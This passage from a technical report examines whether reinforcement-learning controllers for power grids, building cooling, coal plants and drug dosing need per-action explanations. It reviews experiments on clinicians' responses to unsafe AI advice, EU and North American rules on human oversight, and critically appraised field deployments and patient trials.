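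But the experiment measured influence, not the quality of decisions, because experts don't agree on the right doses for sepsis. If explanations had led doctors to follow good advice more and bad advice less, the average influence could have stayed the same. The explanation was also weak. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average, which helps explain why the system put the patient in that group but not why it chose that dose for the group. Some doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

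### Catching unsafe advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how physicians respond to unsafe AI advice. The researchers put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients, four with safe AI advice and two with unsafe advice. The researchers wrote all the advice and made the unsafe doses extreme. They asked the physicians whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically, which is the choice facing a person supervising a closed loop.

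Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations because it also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. The nurse's scripted attempts to change physicians' minds worked 5% of the time.

These results show that doctors can catch gross errors, but they may overstate how many doctors would catch on an ordinary night. The physicians knew that nobody had tested the AI on new patients, they had no time pressure, and a third of the advice was unsafe. Suppose that only 1% of recommendations are unsafe and physicians stop safe and unsafe ones at the same rates as before. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about eight of the ten unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones, so 97% of their interventions would be against safe advice. After months of this, they might well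 intervene less often and miss more of the unsafe doses.

Every recommendation in this experiment came with four explanations: how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important inputs, and three influential training cases. The experiment had no comparison group without explanations, so it can't show what they contributed. Eye tracking provides limited evidence, from the 19 physicians whose glasses worked properly. They looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, with 962 fixations (brief pauses of the gaze) against 704. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small to establish with so few people. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that explanations did not appear to protect the physicians from bad advice, but they acknowledge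 that the study was too small to rule out an effect.

Other clinical results are mixed. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* compares eight clinicians' insulin decisions on 40 patient records without AI, with AI doses alone, and with AI doses and explanations.

Accuracy improved slightly in the insulin study, but the improvement was not statistically significant. In one of the earlier experiments that Nagendran and colleagues review, explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately bad advice about psychiatric drugs. In another, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Explanations did help in a study of chest X-rays, where doctors who were not specialists in reading them became more accurate.

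A decisive experiment would vary both the quality of the advice and the presence of an explanation, then count how often people reject bad advice and accept good advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 83% to 92% in the rejection of unsafe advice, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 210 unsafe recommendations with explanations and 210 without. If each doctor saw two of these, the experiment would need at least 210 doctors.

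### Evidence from control rooms

The evidence on grid operators is much more limited. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance for Power Grid*, studied contingency analysis, in which operators check what would happen if a component failed and act to prevent the resulting violations. A neural network recommended actions in a simulated control room at a US national laboratory. The only participant, a research engineer with control-room experience, solved each scenario with and without the recommendations.

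The one operator in the study was slightly faster without the system's recommendations, though the difference was not statistically significant, and he often disregarded them. The recommendations identified equipment by bus number, while operators use substation names, and they sometimes conflicted with normal procedures. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that making such a system more transparent may not earn trust unless its performance also improves. A study of one person can't establish how operators in general behave, and this one did not compare explained with unexplained advice. It does show that advice can fail for much simpler reasons than a missing explanation.

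A follow-up study, *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023), scored the cost and risk of actions that operations engineers took on a standard 118-bus test grid. An engineer with the recommender scored better than the recommender alone in 83% of scenarios, which supports keeping a person involved. But an engineer with the recommender did as well as or better than one without it in only 57% of scenarios, and scored worse in the rest.

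The Dutch grid operator TenneT takes a different approach with GridOptions, a tool that uses optimisation, not RL, to suggest ways of preventing overloads over the next 24 hours. It shows several options with the evidence for and against each, whereas most tools offer one recommendation to accept or reject. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with all eight of the tool's users, who are senior operators. All eight completed the tasks, some with help, and their average trust score was 69 out of 100. The three who rated the tool's workload said it was minimal. The design is sensible because comparing options gives operators a reason to think. However, the test included no poor options, so it can't show whether operators would notice one.

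Work in other fields suggests that explanations may be more useful for learning about a system than for judging each action. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), explanations did not raise the best performance of people working in teams with an RL agent, but those who heard spoken explanations improved fastest. Ship's officers in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) liked explanations that compared a proposed course with an alternative, but reported more work while supervising. An operator could study such explanations in training, where the extra work does no harm.

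Operators also need training to maintain their own knowledge of the grid. Marot and colleagues warn that persuasive recommendations could lead them to rely on the software and gradually lose that knowledge, leaving them less able to take over when it fails. An explanation can't prevent this if operators only read it and agree, so they need regular practice at solving problems by hand.

### Using a readable policy instead

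In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, Rudin (2019) argues that an explanation added to an opaque model must sometimes be wrong about the model, because if it were always right, it could replace the model. She also disputes the belief that readable models are generally less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful measurements and not raw data such as images. She suggests a rule that nobody should use an opaque model for an important decision if a readable one performs equally well.

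Voltages and glucose levels are meaningful measurements, so her argument applies here. On a small simulated grid, the trees that *Interpretable Policy Distillation* extracted from a neural network even outperformed the network. A readable policy is especially useful when an action takes 200 milliseconds or the patient is asleep, because engineers or clinicians can examine its thresholds before it runs.

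The main obstacle to readable policies is size, since a tree with hundreds of questions is too long for people to follow in practice. A readable policy can also be wrong, and its simplicity may make people too confident in it. Even so, Rudin is right that a developer who wants to use a neural network should first show that a short set of rules does worse on the same tests.

### Finding the cause of a failure

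Suppose a learned controller disconnects 200 MW of customers after a fault that the grid would have survived. If it responded correctly to a false voltage reading, the sensor needs replacing. If it responded badly to a true reading, the policy needs changing. If it made a reasonable choice that turned out to be unnecessary, perhaps nothing needs to change.

Investigators can tell these apart afterwards, without an explanation produced at the moment of the action, because a trained policy is a fixed calculation. If the log contains the policy's inputs and the exact version in use, engineers can rerun it with the suspect reading corrected and see whether the action changes. If the policy chooses partly at random, they also need the random numbers. For an insulin controller like Fox and colleagues', the log needs only one new glucose reading and one dose every five minutes.

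Engineers can sometimes repair a policy without knowing why it failed. Marzari and colleagues call explanation critical, but their method does not use it. They collect the states in which a policy acted unsafely and restart part of its training from them. On a simulated grid with six substations, over 50 training runs for each method, this gave higher rewards and fewer violations than ordinary training.

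But repairing a policy without diagnosing the failure is risky. If the 200 MW error came from a faulty sensor, retraining on the logged readings would teach the policy to ignore genuine low voltages. Rerunning a policy with one input changed is itself a way of explaining it. The need to investigate failures is therefore the strongest argument for explanation, but engineers can investigate with good records and a policy they can rerun, without a paragraph of reasons for every action.

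People who lose power, or the family of an injured patient, may also want to know why it happened, even if the answer would change nothing in future. Their claim to an explanation is based on fairness, so evidence about operators' decisions neither supports nor weakens it.

### What European law requires

*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) states that power grids, as critical infrastructure, must comply with the EU AI Act and therefore need human oversight. But the Act's strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III includes AI in electricity supply among these only when the provider intends it as a safety component.

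An amendment of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, further narrowed the term "safety component". According to the data chapter of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, a safety component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety, and systems that only optimise performance do not count. A controller that prevents blackouts probably qualifies, but one that only reduces network losses probably doesn't, even though a bad setting could endanger the grid.

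A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. That covers closed-loop insulin systems, which European rules place in the highest class of device. For high-risk systems, the main technical duties are these:

- Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life, with tests against measures and probability thresholds that the provider sets beforehand.
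- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output. The instructions must cover its accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output.
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system safely.
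- Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and protection against harmful feedback in systems that keep learning.

None of these requires a reason for every action. The oversight duty depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a 200-millisecond controller could presumably comply through fixed limits, monitoring and a way to switch it off. The Act also requires automatic logs, which are more useful to investigators than to an operator in the moment.

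Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions that significantly affect them. But it applies only to systems listed in Annex III and expressly excludes critical infrastructure. Devices that treat patients are generally high-risk under a different part of the Act. So the Act's clearest right to an explanation covers neither a customer whom a grid controller disconnects nor a patient whose pump gives the wrong dose.

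The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus moved the date for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports, and the date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The postponed duties for Annex III systems include risk management, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy, according to a summary by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The Omnibus also limits some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection, according to Mondaq. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to settle the details.

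### What North American rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses learned controllers mainly through guidance, which is not legally binding but shows manufacturers what evidence the agency expects. Its 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control, which covers devices that adjust treatment automatically from measurements of the body, focuses on hazards, sensors, testing, fallback modes and what users need to know to take over. A January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices adds recommendations on describing the model, its data and its performance in different patient groups. Both recommend transparency about the device, but neither makes approval depend on a reason for each dose.

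US law does favor explainable software in one case. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An insulin pump doesn't qualify, because it acts on sensor signals and treats the patient directly.

For the grid, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards. These require certified operators in real-time control positions and make grid operators responsible for acting to keep the system reliable. The standard closest to learned emergency control is PRC-012-2, on remedial action schemes, which automatically disconnect generation or customers, or reconfigure the grid, under preset conditions. The regional reliability coordinator reviews a scheme before it enters service. After each operation, or failure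 to operate, the owner normally has 120 days to help establish four things:

- whether the right conditions triggered the scheme;
- whether it responded as designed;
- whether it solved the problem;
- whether it caused any harm to the grid.

An owner could answer most of these questions from logs and simulations. The second is harder to answer for a neural network, because "as designed" implies that somebody specified the correct response. NERC's definition also refers to "predetermined" conditions, and it is unclear whether conditions that a policy has learned would count. A short set of readable rules would avoid both problems.

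| Rules | Reasons for each decision | Transparency | Human oversight | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FDA closed-loop guidance | No | Yes, about the device's state and limits | Yes, including taking over | Yes |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | No | Yes | Mainly through information for users | Yes |
| NERC standards | No | To reviewers | Yes, by certified operators | Yes |

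State regulators are starting to ask the more basic question of where utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission's concerns included transparency problems and "functional brittleness". An inventory doesn't explain any decision, but regulators need to know which controllers are in use before they can examine them.

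### Updating a controller after approval

Approval normally covers a particular version, which is a problem for a policy that its developers want to retrain. The FDA addresses this with predetermined change control plans, on which it issued final guidance in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

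For an insulin controller, a plan might allow retraining on new glucose data while the maximum dose and the cap on active insulin stay fixed. The manufacturer could release a new version only if it passed the same tests as the old one, with separate limits for children and other groups at higher risk. A change outside the plan, such as treating a new group of patients, could need another application.

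Similarly, under the EU AI Act, a change does not trigger a new assessment if the provider specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it. Systems that were on the market before the high-risk duties take effect are exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A manufacturer could argue that retraining changes a policy's parameters but not its design, even though those parameters determine every action the policy takes.

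The EU may also relax its device rules. According to the medical technology chapter of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, a December 2025 proposal would lower the risk class of some software and active implants. It would also let manufacturers rely on a wider range of evidence, including computer-based studies. That would help developers of learned controllers, whose evidence comes mostly from simulators, but it would make the accuracy of those simulators more important.

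Grid rules are stricter. Under PRC-012-2, a change to a remedial action scheme's logic needs a new review unless it corrects an error, and the coordinator has up to four months to complete the review. An operator that retrained a learned scheme every month could have three newer versions waiting before the coordinator finished reviewing the first.

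## What deployments in power and energy systems have reported

The Jiangsu prototype is the only RL grid controller described so far that has exchanged data with a live grid. Outside the grid, learned controllers have advised the operators of coal-fired power stations and directly run the cooling equipment of large buildings. The published reports differ widely in how much control the software had and how carefully the results were measured.

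### The Jiangsu control centre

Diao and colleagues installed their prototype, which sets voltages for 12 generators in a network of 45 substations, in November 2019. They report these results for five-minute snapshots from 3 December 2019 to 13 January 2020:

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Snapshots collected | 7,249 |
| Snapshots for which the controller gave valid controls | 99.41% |
| Snapshots with a voltage violation beforehand | 1,019 |
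| Violations fully resolved | 1,014 |
| Violations reduced but not resolved | 5 |
| Average cut in network losses | 3.64% |

These results come from power-flow software of the kind the operators use, not from measurements on the grid. The software calculated where voltages and line flows would settle if the plants adopted the proposed setpoints. This is a reasonable check of steady-state limits, but the training relied on the same kind of calculation, so an error in the network model would affect both the training and the check. Diao and colleagues did not simulate short circuits, so their results don't measure transient stability.

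The 99.41% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define "valid". The remaining 0.59% is 43 snapshots. At most five of those can be the unresolved voltage violations, so at least 38 failed for some other reason, such as an overloaded line, a calculation that didn't converge, or too small a cut in losses. An operator would want to know which, because overloading a line in a healthy network is much more worrying than failing to save energy.

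The data also cover only 60% of the 12,096 five-minute intervals in the six weeks. Diao and colleagues used only snapshots whose power-flow calculation converged. If the missing intervals include failures to converge, the test left out some of the moments when the grid was most stressed or its measurements were worst.

The split between training and test data is a bigger problem. The researchers added two copies of the data set, shuffled the snapshots, and put 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. If the shuffle included all three copies, the controller would already have trained on about 96% of the test set, because the chance that both duplicates of a test snapshot also landed in the test set is only about 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Removing the copies would help but would not be enough, because a grid usually changes little in five minutes and a random split puts near-identical snapshots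 in both sets. Training on December and testing on January would have been fairer.

The figures in the table may not have this problem. Diao and colleagues say these figures come from real-time application during the same six weeks, and a snapshot that arrives live is new to the controller. But they don't say whether they recorded each result on arrival or calculated it afterwards with an agent that had trained on the same data.

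The estimated savings have another weakness. If operators didn't apply the setpoints, each snapshot shows the grid as the existing controls left it, so the agent was never tested on the effects of its own earlier actions. Its reward also doesn't penalize setpoint changes that a plant operator would object to, such as raising a plant's voltage at noon and lowering it at 12:05.

A closed-loop pilot was under way when the paper appeared, but it would switch capacitors and reactors. The prototype adjusts generator voltages, so a successful pilot would be evidence about a different controller.

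### The East China study

*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) reports larger tests on grid data from East China, with the same learning algorithm and voltage band as in Jiangsu. The software runs on a server in a provincial control centre and receives live data every five minutes. The table shows the four main tests. An attempt is one proposed action followed by a power-flow calculation.

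| Task | Data | Reported result | Most attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | About 9,000 snapshots, a third for testing | All violations fixed | 2 |
| Voltage and losses | Size not given separately | All violations fixed, losses down about 1% | Not given |
| Five main transmission corridors | 51,891 snapshots, a third for testing | All flows within 90% of their limits | 3 |
| All high-voltage lines in the province | Size not given separately | All overloads fixed | 4 |

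The paper doesn't report how many violations the test data contained, so the perfect score means little. If violations were as common as in Jiangsu, about 420 of the 3,000 voltage test snapshots would have contained one. Fixing all 420 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.7%, or higher if many of those snapshots came from the same few days. The paper also doesn't report whether the researchers separated training and test data by date.

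The comparison with existing equipment is more useful than in many simulated studies because the province already had automatic systems controlling voltage and generator output around the clock, and the RL agent worked on the violations that remained. This may be why it saved only about 1% of losses, since the top level of such a voltage system is already meant to reduce them. The paper claims better performance than existing approaches but includes no test of a conventional optimiser on the same snapshots with the same equipment, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from RL or from adjusting the grid a second time.

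The paper describes its case studies as taking place in a "real-world operational environment". This means that the computers were in a control centre and used the operators' software. The actions were calculated but not carried out, as in the ISO New England tests, and the paper reports no results from a closed-loop pilot. In its design, a power-flow calculation checks each action before anyone implements it.

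That check would not protect transient stability, because raising a generator's output can shorten its critical clearing time without breaking any steady-state limit. The line-flow agent changes the output of up to 150 generators, by as much as 8% when it manages the whole province. The study includes no fault simulations.

The researchers recommend retraining the agent daily, so an operator would be using a policy with at most a day's record.

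### Advice for coal-plant operators

In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe an offline RL system used at four large coal-fired power stations in China. It recommends settings for the coal feed, air valves and other equipment so that the coal burns more completely. They estimate that raising the efficiency of a 600 MW unit by 0.5% would save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

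The system learns from one or two years of a plant's records, with readings from more than 800 sensors. Because an accurate simulator of a boiler is so hard to build, the team trained a neural network on the records to serve as one, then limited how far the policy could rely on it:

1. They slightly disturb the inputs of each simulated step. If the prediction changes a lot, they discard the step as unreliable.
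2. They estimate how common the remaining combinations of conditions and actions are in the real records.
3. They reduce the reward for rare combinations, which discourages the policy from using actions that the plant has hardly ever tried.

In use, the system recommends control settings, and the operator decides whether to apply them. A screen shows the current value of each control above the recommended one. Red marks a large gap between the two, and yellow marks a medium one.

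Zhan and colleagues report six tests, all at two of the four plants. They say they also ran experiments at the other two plants but give no results.

| Plant | Load | Length of test | Largest rise in combustion efficiency, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.52 |
| Nanning | 290 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.48 |
| Langfang | 200 MW | 79 minutes | 0.65 |
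| Langfang | 250 MW | 63 minutes | 0.56 |
| Langfang | 300 MW | 125 minutes | 0.51 |

These are before-and-after comparisons without a control period, and the reported gain is the maximum rise over the starting value, which tends to exaggerate the improvement. If efficiency readings varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of 60 independent readings would be about 0.46 points above the average even if nothing had improved, which is close to the reported gains.

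Other measurements make it more likely that the improvement was real. In the 200 MW test, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7°C to 128.1°C, so less heat was escaping up the chimney. In the 300 MW test, the carbon left in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%. But operators who know that researchers are watching may run a boiler more carefully than usual. The researchers could have separated the two effects by alternating periods with and without the recommendations over several weeks.

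The limits include load, internal pressure and temperature. The algorithm combines all violations into one weighted cost and uses Lagrangian relaxation to keep the expected discounted total below an allowance. This is a soft constraint, and a policy could use up the whole allowance on pressure violations alone. The paper says the system "ensures safe operation" at all four plants, but it doesn't report how many violations occurred, how often operators rejected a recommendation, or any test during a sudden change in load. Because an operator made every adjustment, a few hours without accidents is weak evidence that the policy itself is safe.

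### Commercial cooling under direct control

The strongest field evidence comes from *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems, to control the chilled-water plants at two sites. One site's plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other's served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

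The controller, called BCOOLER, builds on one that Google used in its data centres. Every five minutes it chooses 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy every fixed limit on its actions.
2. Ten neural networks predict the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 limited quantities, such as the temperature of the water supply.
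3. For each limited quantity, it adds the standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average, and rejects the combination if the result is over the limit.
4. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar adjustment for disagreement between the networks. In 5% of cases it tries a promising but less certain one, to collect information.

Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F and the networks predict 44.7°F on average. BCOOLER adds one standard deviation of their predictions to that average. If the standard deviation is 0.4°F, it rejects the settings, because 45.1°F is over the limit. If it is 0.2°F, the settings pass. The method is in effect a shield with a learned model. Even if the standard deviation correctly described the prediction error and the errors were normally distributed, settings for which the sum is exactly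 45°F would still break the limit about 16% of the time.

BCOOLER learned partly by trial and error on real equipment, taking about 14 exploratory actions a day. Such exploration would be hard to defend on a transmission grid or in a patient, but a building that gets slightly too warm for a while usually does no lasting harm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists reliance on accurate simulators among the limits on RL's successes. BCOOLER is a partial exception because its developers had no accurate simulator of either plant. They relied on extensive engineering knowledge and hand-written rules for the number of chillers to run.

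#### How much energy it saved

Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, so that weather and demand were similar for both. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, which made it a stronger baseline than the average plant's controller.

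This is a much better design than a before-and-after test, but the averaging could overstate the total saving. The researchers weighted the difference in each group of conditions by the time spent in it, but the paper doesn't say whether they averaged percentages or kilowatts. Averaging percentages would overstate the saving because BCOOLER did best at low load. Suppose a plant spends half its time at 200 kW, where the controller saves 20%, and half at 800 kW, where it saves 5%. The time-weighted average is 12.5%, but the plant saves only 8% of its energy.

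The three-month trials also didn't cover a full year, which matters because BCOOLER saved less in hot weather, when the equipment runs near its maximum and there is little to optimise. Each site had only about 45 days under RL control. The developers retrained the networks daily, so the results are evidence for the whole procedure of retraining and checking rather than for one fixed policy.

#### Limits and the right to take over

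Managers and engineers at the two sites defined 59 limits on actions and 24 on observations. BCOOLER could guarantee only the limits on actions, and the design permitted small violations of the limits on observations.

Luo and colleagues measured violations, which most field reports do not. For one of the two trials, they chart how well each controller satisfied each observation limit. BCOOLER met the limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. The chart doesn't show how many separate violations there were, how long they lasted or how large they were. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the engineers relaxed those limits along the way.

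The arrangements for taking over were unusually clear:

- Trane's controller ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER took over only after an operator flipped a switch.
- The building's own control system checked each action and could change it.
- Control returned to the old rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or could not find an acceptable action.
- Either company could switch BCOOLER off, and only a person at Trane could switch it back on.

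This makes the trials a supervised closed loop, the fourth of the five levels of use. The paper doesn't report how often the automatic fallback took over, which would be valuable to know. If the fallback takes over whenever the controller does badly, the violation rate can be low partly because the old rules handle the hardest hours.

Sensor errors are another difficulty. At one point the thermometers inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the main supply thermometer. BCOOLER learned to set the chillers to 47°F to get 45°F at the main sensor, where the limit applied. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it did save energy. But if a technician recalibrated the chiller thermometers, the same setting would produce water at 47°F until the controller adapted. If the main thermometer was the faulty one, the water was already too warm and the violation record would not show it.

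#### Checking the model before use

BCOOLER did not give operators a reason for each action, but its developers examined what the networks had learned before letting them control anything. Early versions predicted energy use from the weather and the load but ignored the controller's settings. Their average prediction error was still low because the old controller had rarely varied those settings.

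The developers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. In plant records, for example, two chillers used more power than one at a load of 200 tons of cooling (about 700 kW of heat), but less at 800 tons. A network that predicted no difference failed the test. The team collected a few dozen such relationships and used a combined score on them as the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new version. These tests gave engineers an explanation before approval and revealed a serious defect that ordinary accuracy figures had missed.

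### Turbines, telecoms sites and a Nordic office

Su and colleagues describe three more cases, but with too little detail to judge them.

In 2019 the Dubai utility DEWA and Siemens Energy developed a controller that uses RL and a computer model of a gas turbine to adjust the turbine's temperature and reduce emissions. It now runs on four turbines. The review's figure of about 25% fewer outages is a projected benefit of turbine upgrades, not a measured effect of RL.

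The Canadian telecoms company TELUS and the Vector Institute, a research centre, tested an RL system to cool small data centres. The pilots indicated a cut of nearly 12% in annual electricity use. This figure is quite plausible because it is similar to the savings in the DeepMind trials, but the review doesn't give the baseline the researchers used.

In 2020, RL agents took control of heating and ventilation in a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in Northern Europe and reportedly cut spending on them by 54% without reducing comfort. The building was already efficient, so such a large cut needs strong evidence. Lower energy prices can also reduce spending, and the pandemic emptied many commercial buildings that year. The review doesn't explain how the comparison accounted for either.

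In Germany, NS Energy reports, the utility Stadtwerk am See and several research institutes have developed prototype AI controllers for low-voltage networks. They used data from an industrial estate to simulate grid control, and simulation is the lowest of the five levels. The article doesn't say that the controllers use RL. It does say that local grid operators in many parts of Germany know very little about the state of individual lines, so they would have to install sensors before these or any other learned controllers could work.

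### Does deployment make a controller safe?

Su and colleagues do not separate safe RL from ordinary RL in their list of real cases because, they argue, any method deployed in practice "must inherently adhere to safe RL principles and avoid constraint violations". Operators would be sensible to insist on this, but it is wrong as a description of deployed systems. BCOOLER broke some of its limits, as did the conventional controller it replaced.

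Assuming that deployment proves a controller safe also means that no field experience can count against the method. Published cases are already a favourable sample, because a company that abandons a pilot after the controller takes a series of bad actions has little reason to write a paper about it.

A more serious objection is that the assumption credits the algorithm with protection that came from elsewhere. The Jiangsu agent trained with an ordinary fixed penalty, which the review describes as a poor way to enforce physical limits. It appears harmless because there is no report that anyone carried out its actions. DeepThermal uses a recognised safe RL technique, but the review classes it as one that encourages safety without guaranteeing it, and the plant operators made every change. In the cooling trials, the algorithm's own filter, the building's checks and the automatic fallback all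 helped. For good reason, none of the reports includes a test of the policy without these protections, so none can show how safe the policy is on its own.

The distinction matters when a plant wants to give a system more control. A power station that has used DeepThermal as an adviser for a year might propose to let it adjust the valves directly. The year of safe use would not be enough to support the change, contrary to the review's assumption, because the operators may have ignored dangerous recommendations. The station would also need a record of which recommendations they refused and why.

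Elsewhere in the review, Su and colleagues recommend measures for real deployments, including the violation rate, the average and largest excess over a limit, and the change in violations under disturbances. Their descriptions of the deployed systems include none of these.

### The cases compared

None of the field reports describes a controller that gave a reason for each action, yet the coal plants and cooling sites used theirs. This is some evidence against the claim that operators will not accept a learned controller without explanations. But people in both settings could see the results within minutes or hours and easily return to the old method. A grid operator deciding whether to trust a controller during a rare fault could do neither, so these cases are weak evidence that explanations are unnecessary in that situation.

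In the table, "not stated" means that the published account cited above gives no information.

| System | Level of use | Duration | Violation measure | Transient-stability evidence | Explanation supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu voltage control | Silent running, perhaps advisory | Six weeks of results | 5 of 1,019 violations unresolved, by calculation | None | None reported |
| East China voltage and line-flow control | Tests on recorded data, with software connected to live data | Line-flow data from January to July 2020 | All resolved, by calculation; number not stated | None | None reported |
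| DeepThermal | Advisory | Six published tests of about one to two hours | None | None | Recommended values and the size of the gap, without reasons |
| DeepMind and Trane cooling | Supervised closed loop | Three months at each of two sites, on alternate days | How well each limit was met, charted for one site | Not applicable | None for each action; engineers tested the model's predictions |
| DEWA and Siemens gas turbines | Probably closed loop; supervision not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
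| TELUS data-centre cooling | Pilot; level not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not applicable | Not stated |
| Northern European building | Closed loop; supervision not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not applicable | Not stated |
| German low-voltage prototypes (not stated to be RL) | Simulation with site data | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

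## What trials of learned control in patients have reported

RL policies have influenced the treatment of real people in at least three published projects, on anaesthesia, brain stimulation and insulin. These three projects treated fewer than 60 people in total. In the anaesthesia and brain stimulation projects, the policy directly controlled a pump or an implant for about an hour or less at a time, while clinicians watched. In the insulin project, the policy recommended doses over several days and doctors decided whether to give them.

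### Propofol in healthy volunteers

Anaesthetists infuse the drug propofol into a vein to keep a patient unconscious. In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) let an RL policy control the infusion in 15 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 26. A monitor estimated the depth of anaesthesia with the bispectral index (BIS), a score calculated from the brain's electrical activity. A fully awake person scores close to 100, and zero means no detectable activity.

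The control problem resembles insulin dosing. A change in the infusion can take more than two minutes to affect the BIS, and the controller can add propofol but can't remove it. The researchers trained the policy on a simulated patient, then tested it on 1,000 simulated patients who differed in age, sensitivity to the drug and response to painful events. They kept the policy fixed after training, partly because an ethics board would more easily approve a policy that didn't change during use. Its only inputs are the gap between the BIS and its target and the change in that gap, so the whole policy would fit on a single chart, which an anaesthetist could check far more easily than a large neural network.

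Each volunteer spent roughly 30 minutes at a BIS target of 40 and 30 minutes at 60, a lighter level. Partway through each period, the researchers applied an electrical stimulus to the thigh to imitate the pain of surgery. The controller ran as a supervised closed loop. An anaesthetist switched it on and the team monitored vital signs, but nobody approved individual doses.

The goal was to keep the BIS within 5 points of its target 80% of the time. The paper's summary suggests that the controller achieved this overall, but its figures for individual volunteers indicate otherwise.

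| BIS target | Median time within 5 points, from the summary | Median of the individual results | Volunteers at 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 79.0% | 67.2% | 2 of 15 |
| 60 | 92.8% | 89.1% | 10 of 15 |
| Both together | 85.5% | 76.1% | 4 of 15 |

If the individual figures are right, the controller missed its goal. It also did worse in people than in simulation, where the median was 82.4%.

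The study had no control group. Moore and colleagues compared their results only with figures from other studies, and young, healthy volunteers like theirs are easier to control than surgical patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection*, a later review, nevertheless says that the RL controller was more accurate and stable than the "conventional technique". Moore, Quasny and Doufas (2011) had earlier compared RL with a conventional feedback controller in *Reinforcement Learning Versus Proportional-Integral-Derivative Control of Hypnosis in a Simulated Intraoperative Patient*, but they used simulated patients.

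The volunteers also behaved in ways the simulator had not included. One had a cold and coughed so much that the BIS was within 5 points of the deeper target only 28% of the time. Five of the eight whose target was raised from 40 to 60 apparently drifted into natural sleep. The controller correctly stopped the infusion, but sleep kept the BIS low. In one case a clinician had to wake the volunteer after ten minutes without propofol.

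That mistake was harmless because it led to less drug, but the opposite mistake could be dangerous. Facial muscle activity can raise the BIS when the patient is no more awake. A controller that relied on the BIS alone would then give more propofol, which can depress breathing and lower blood pressure.

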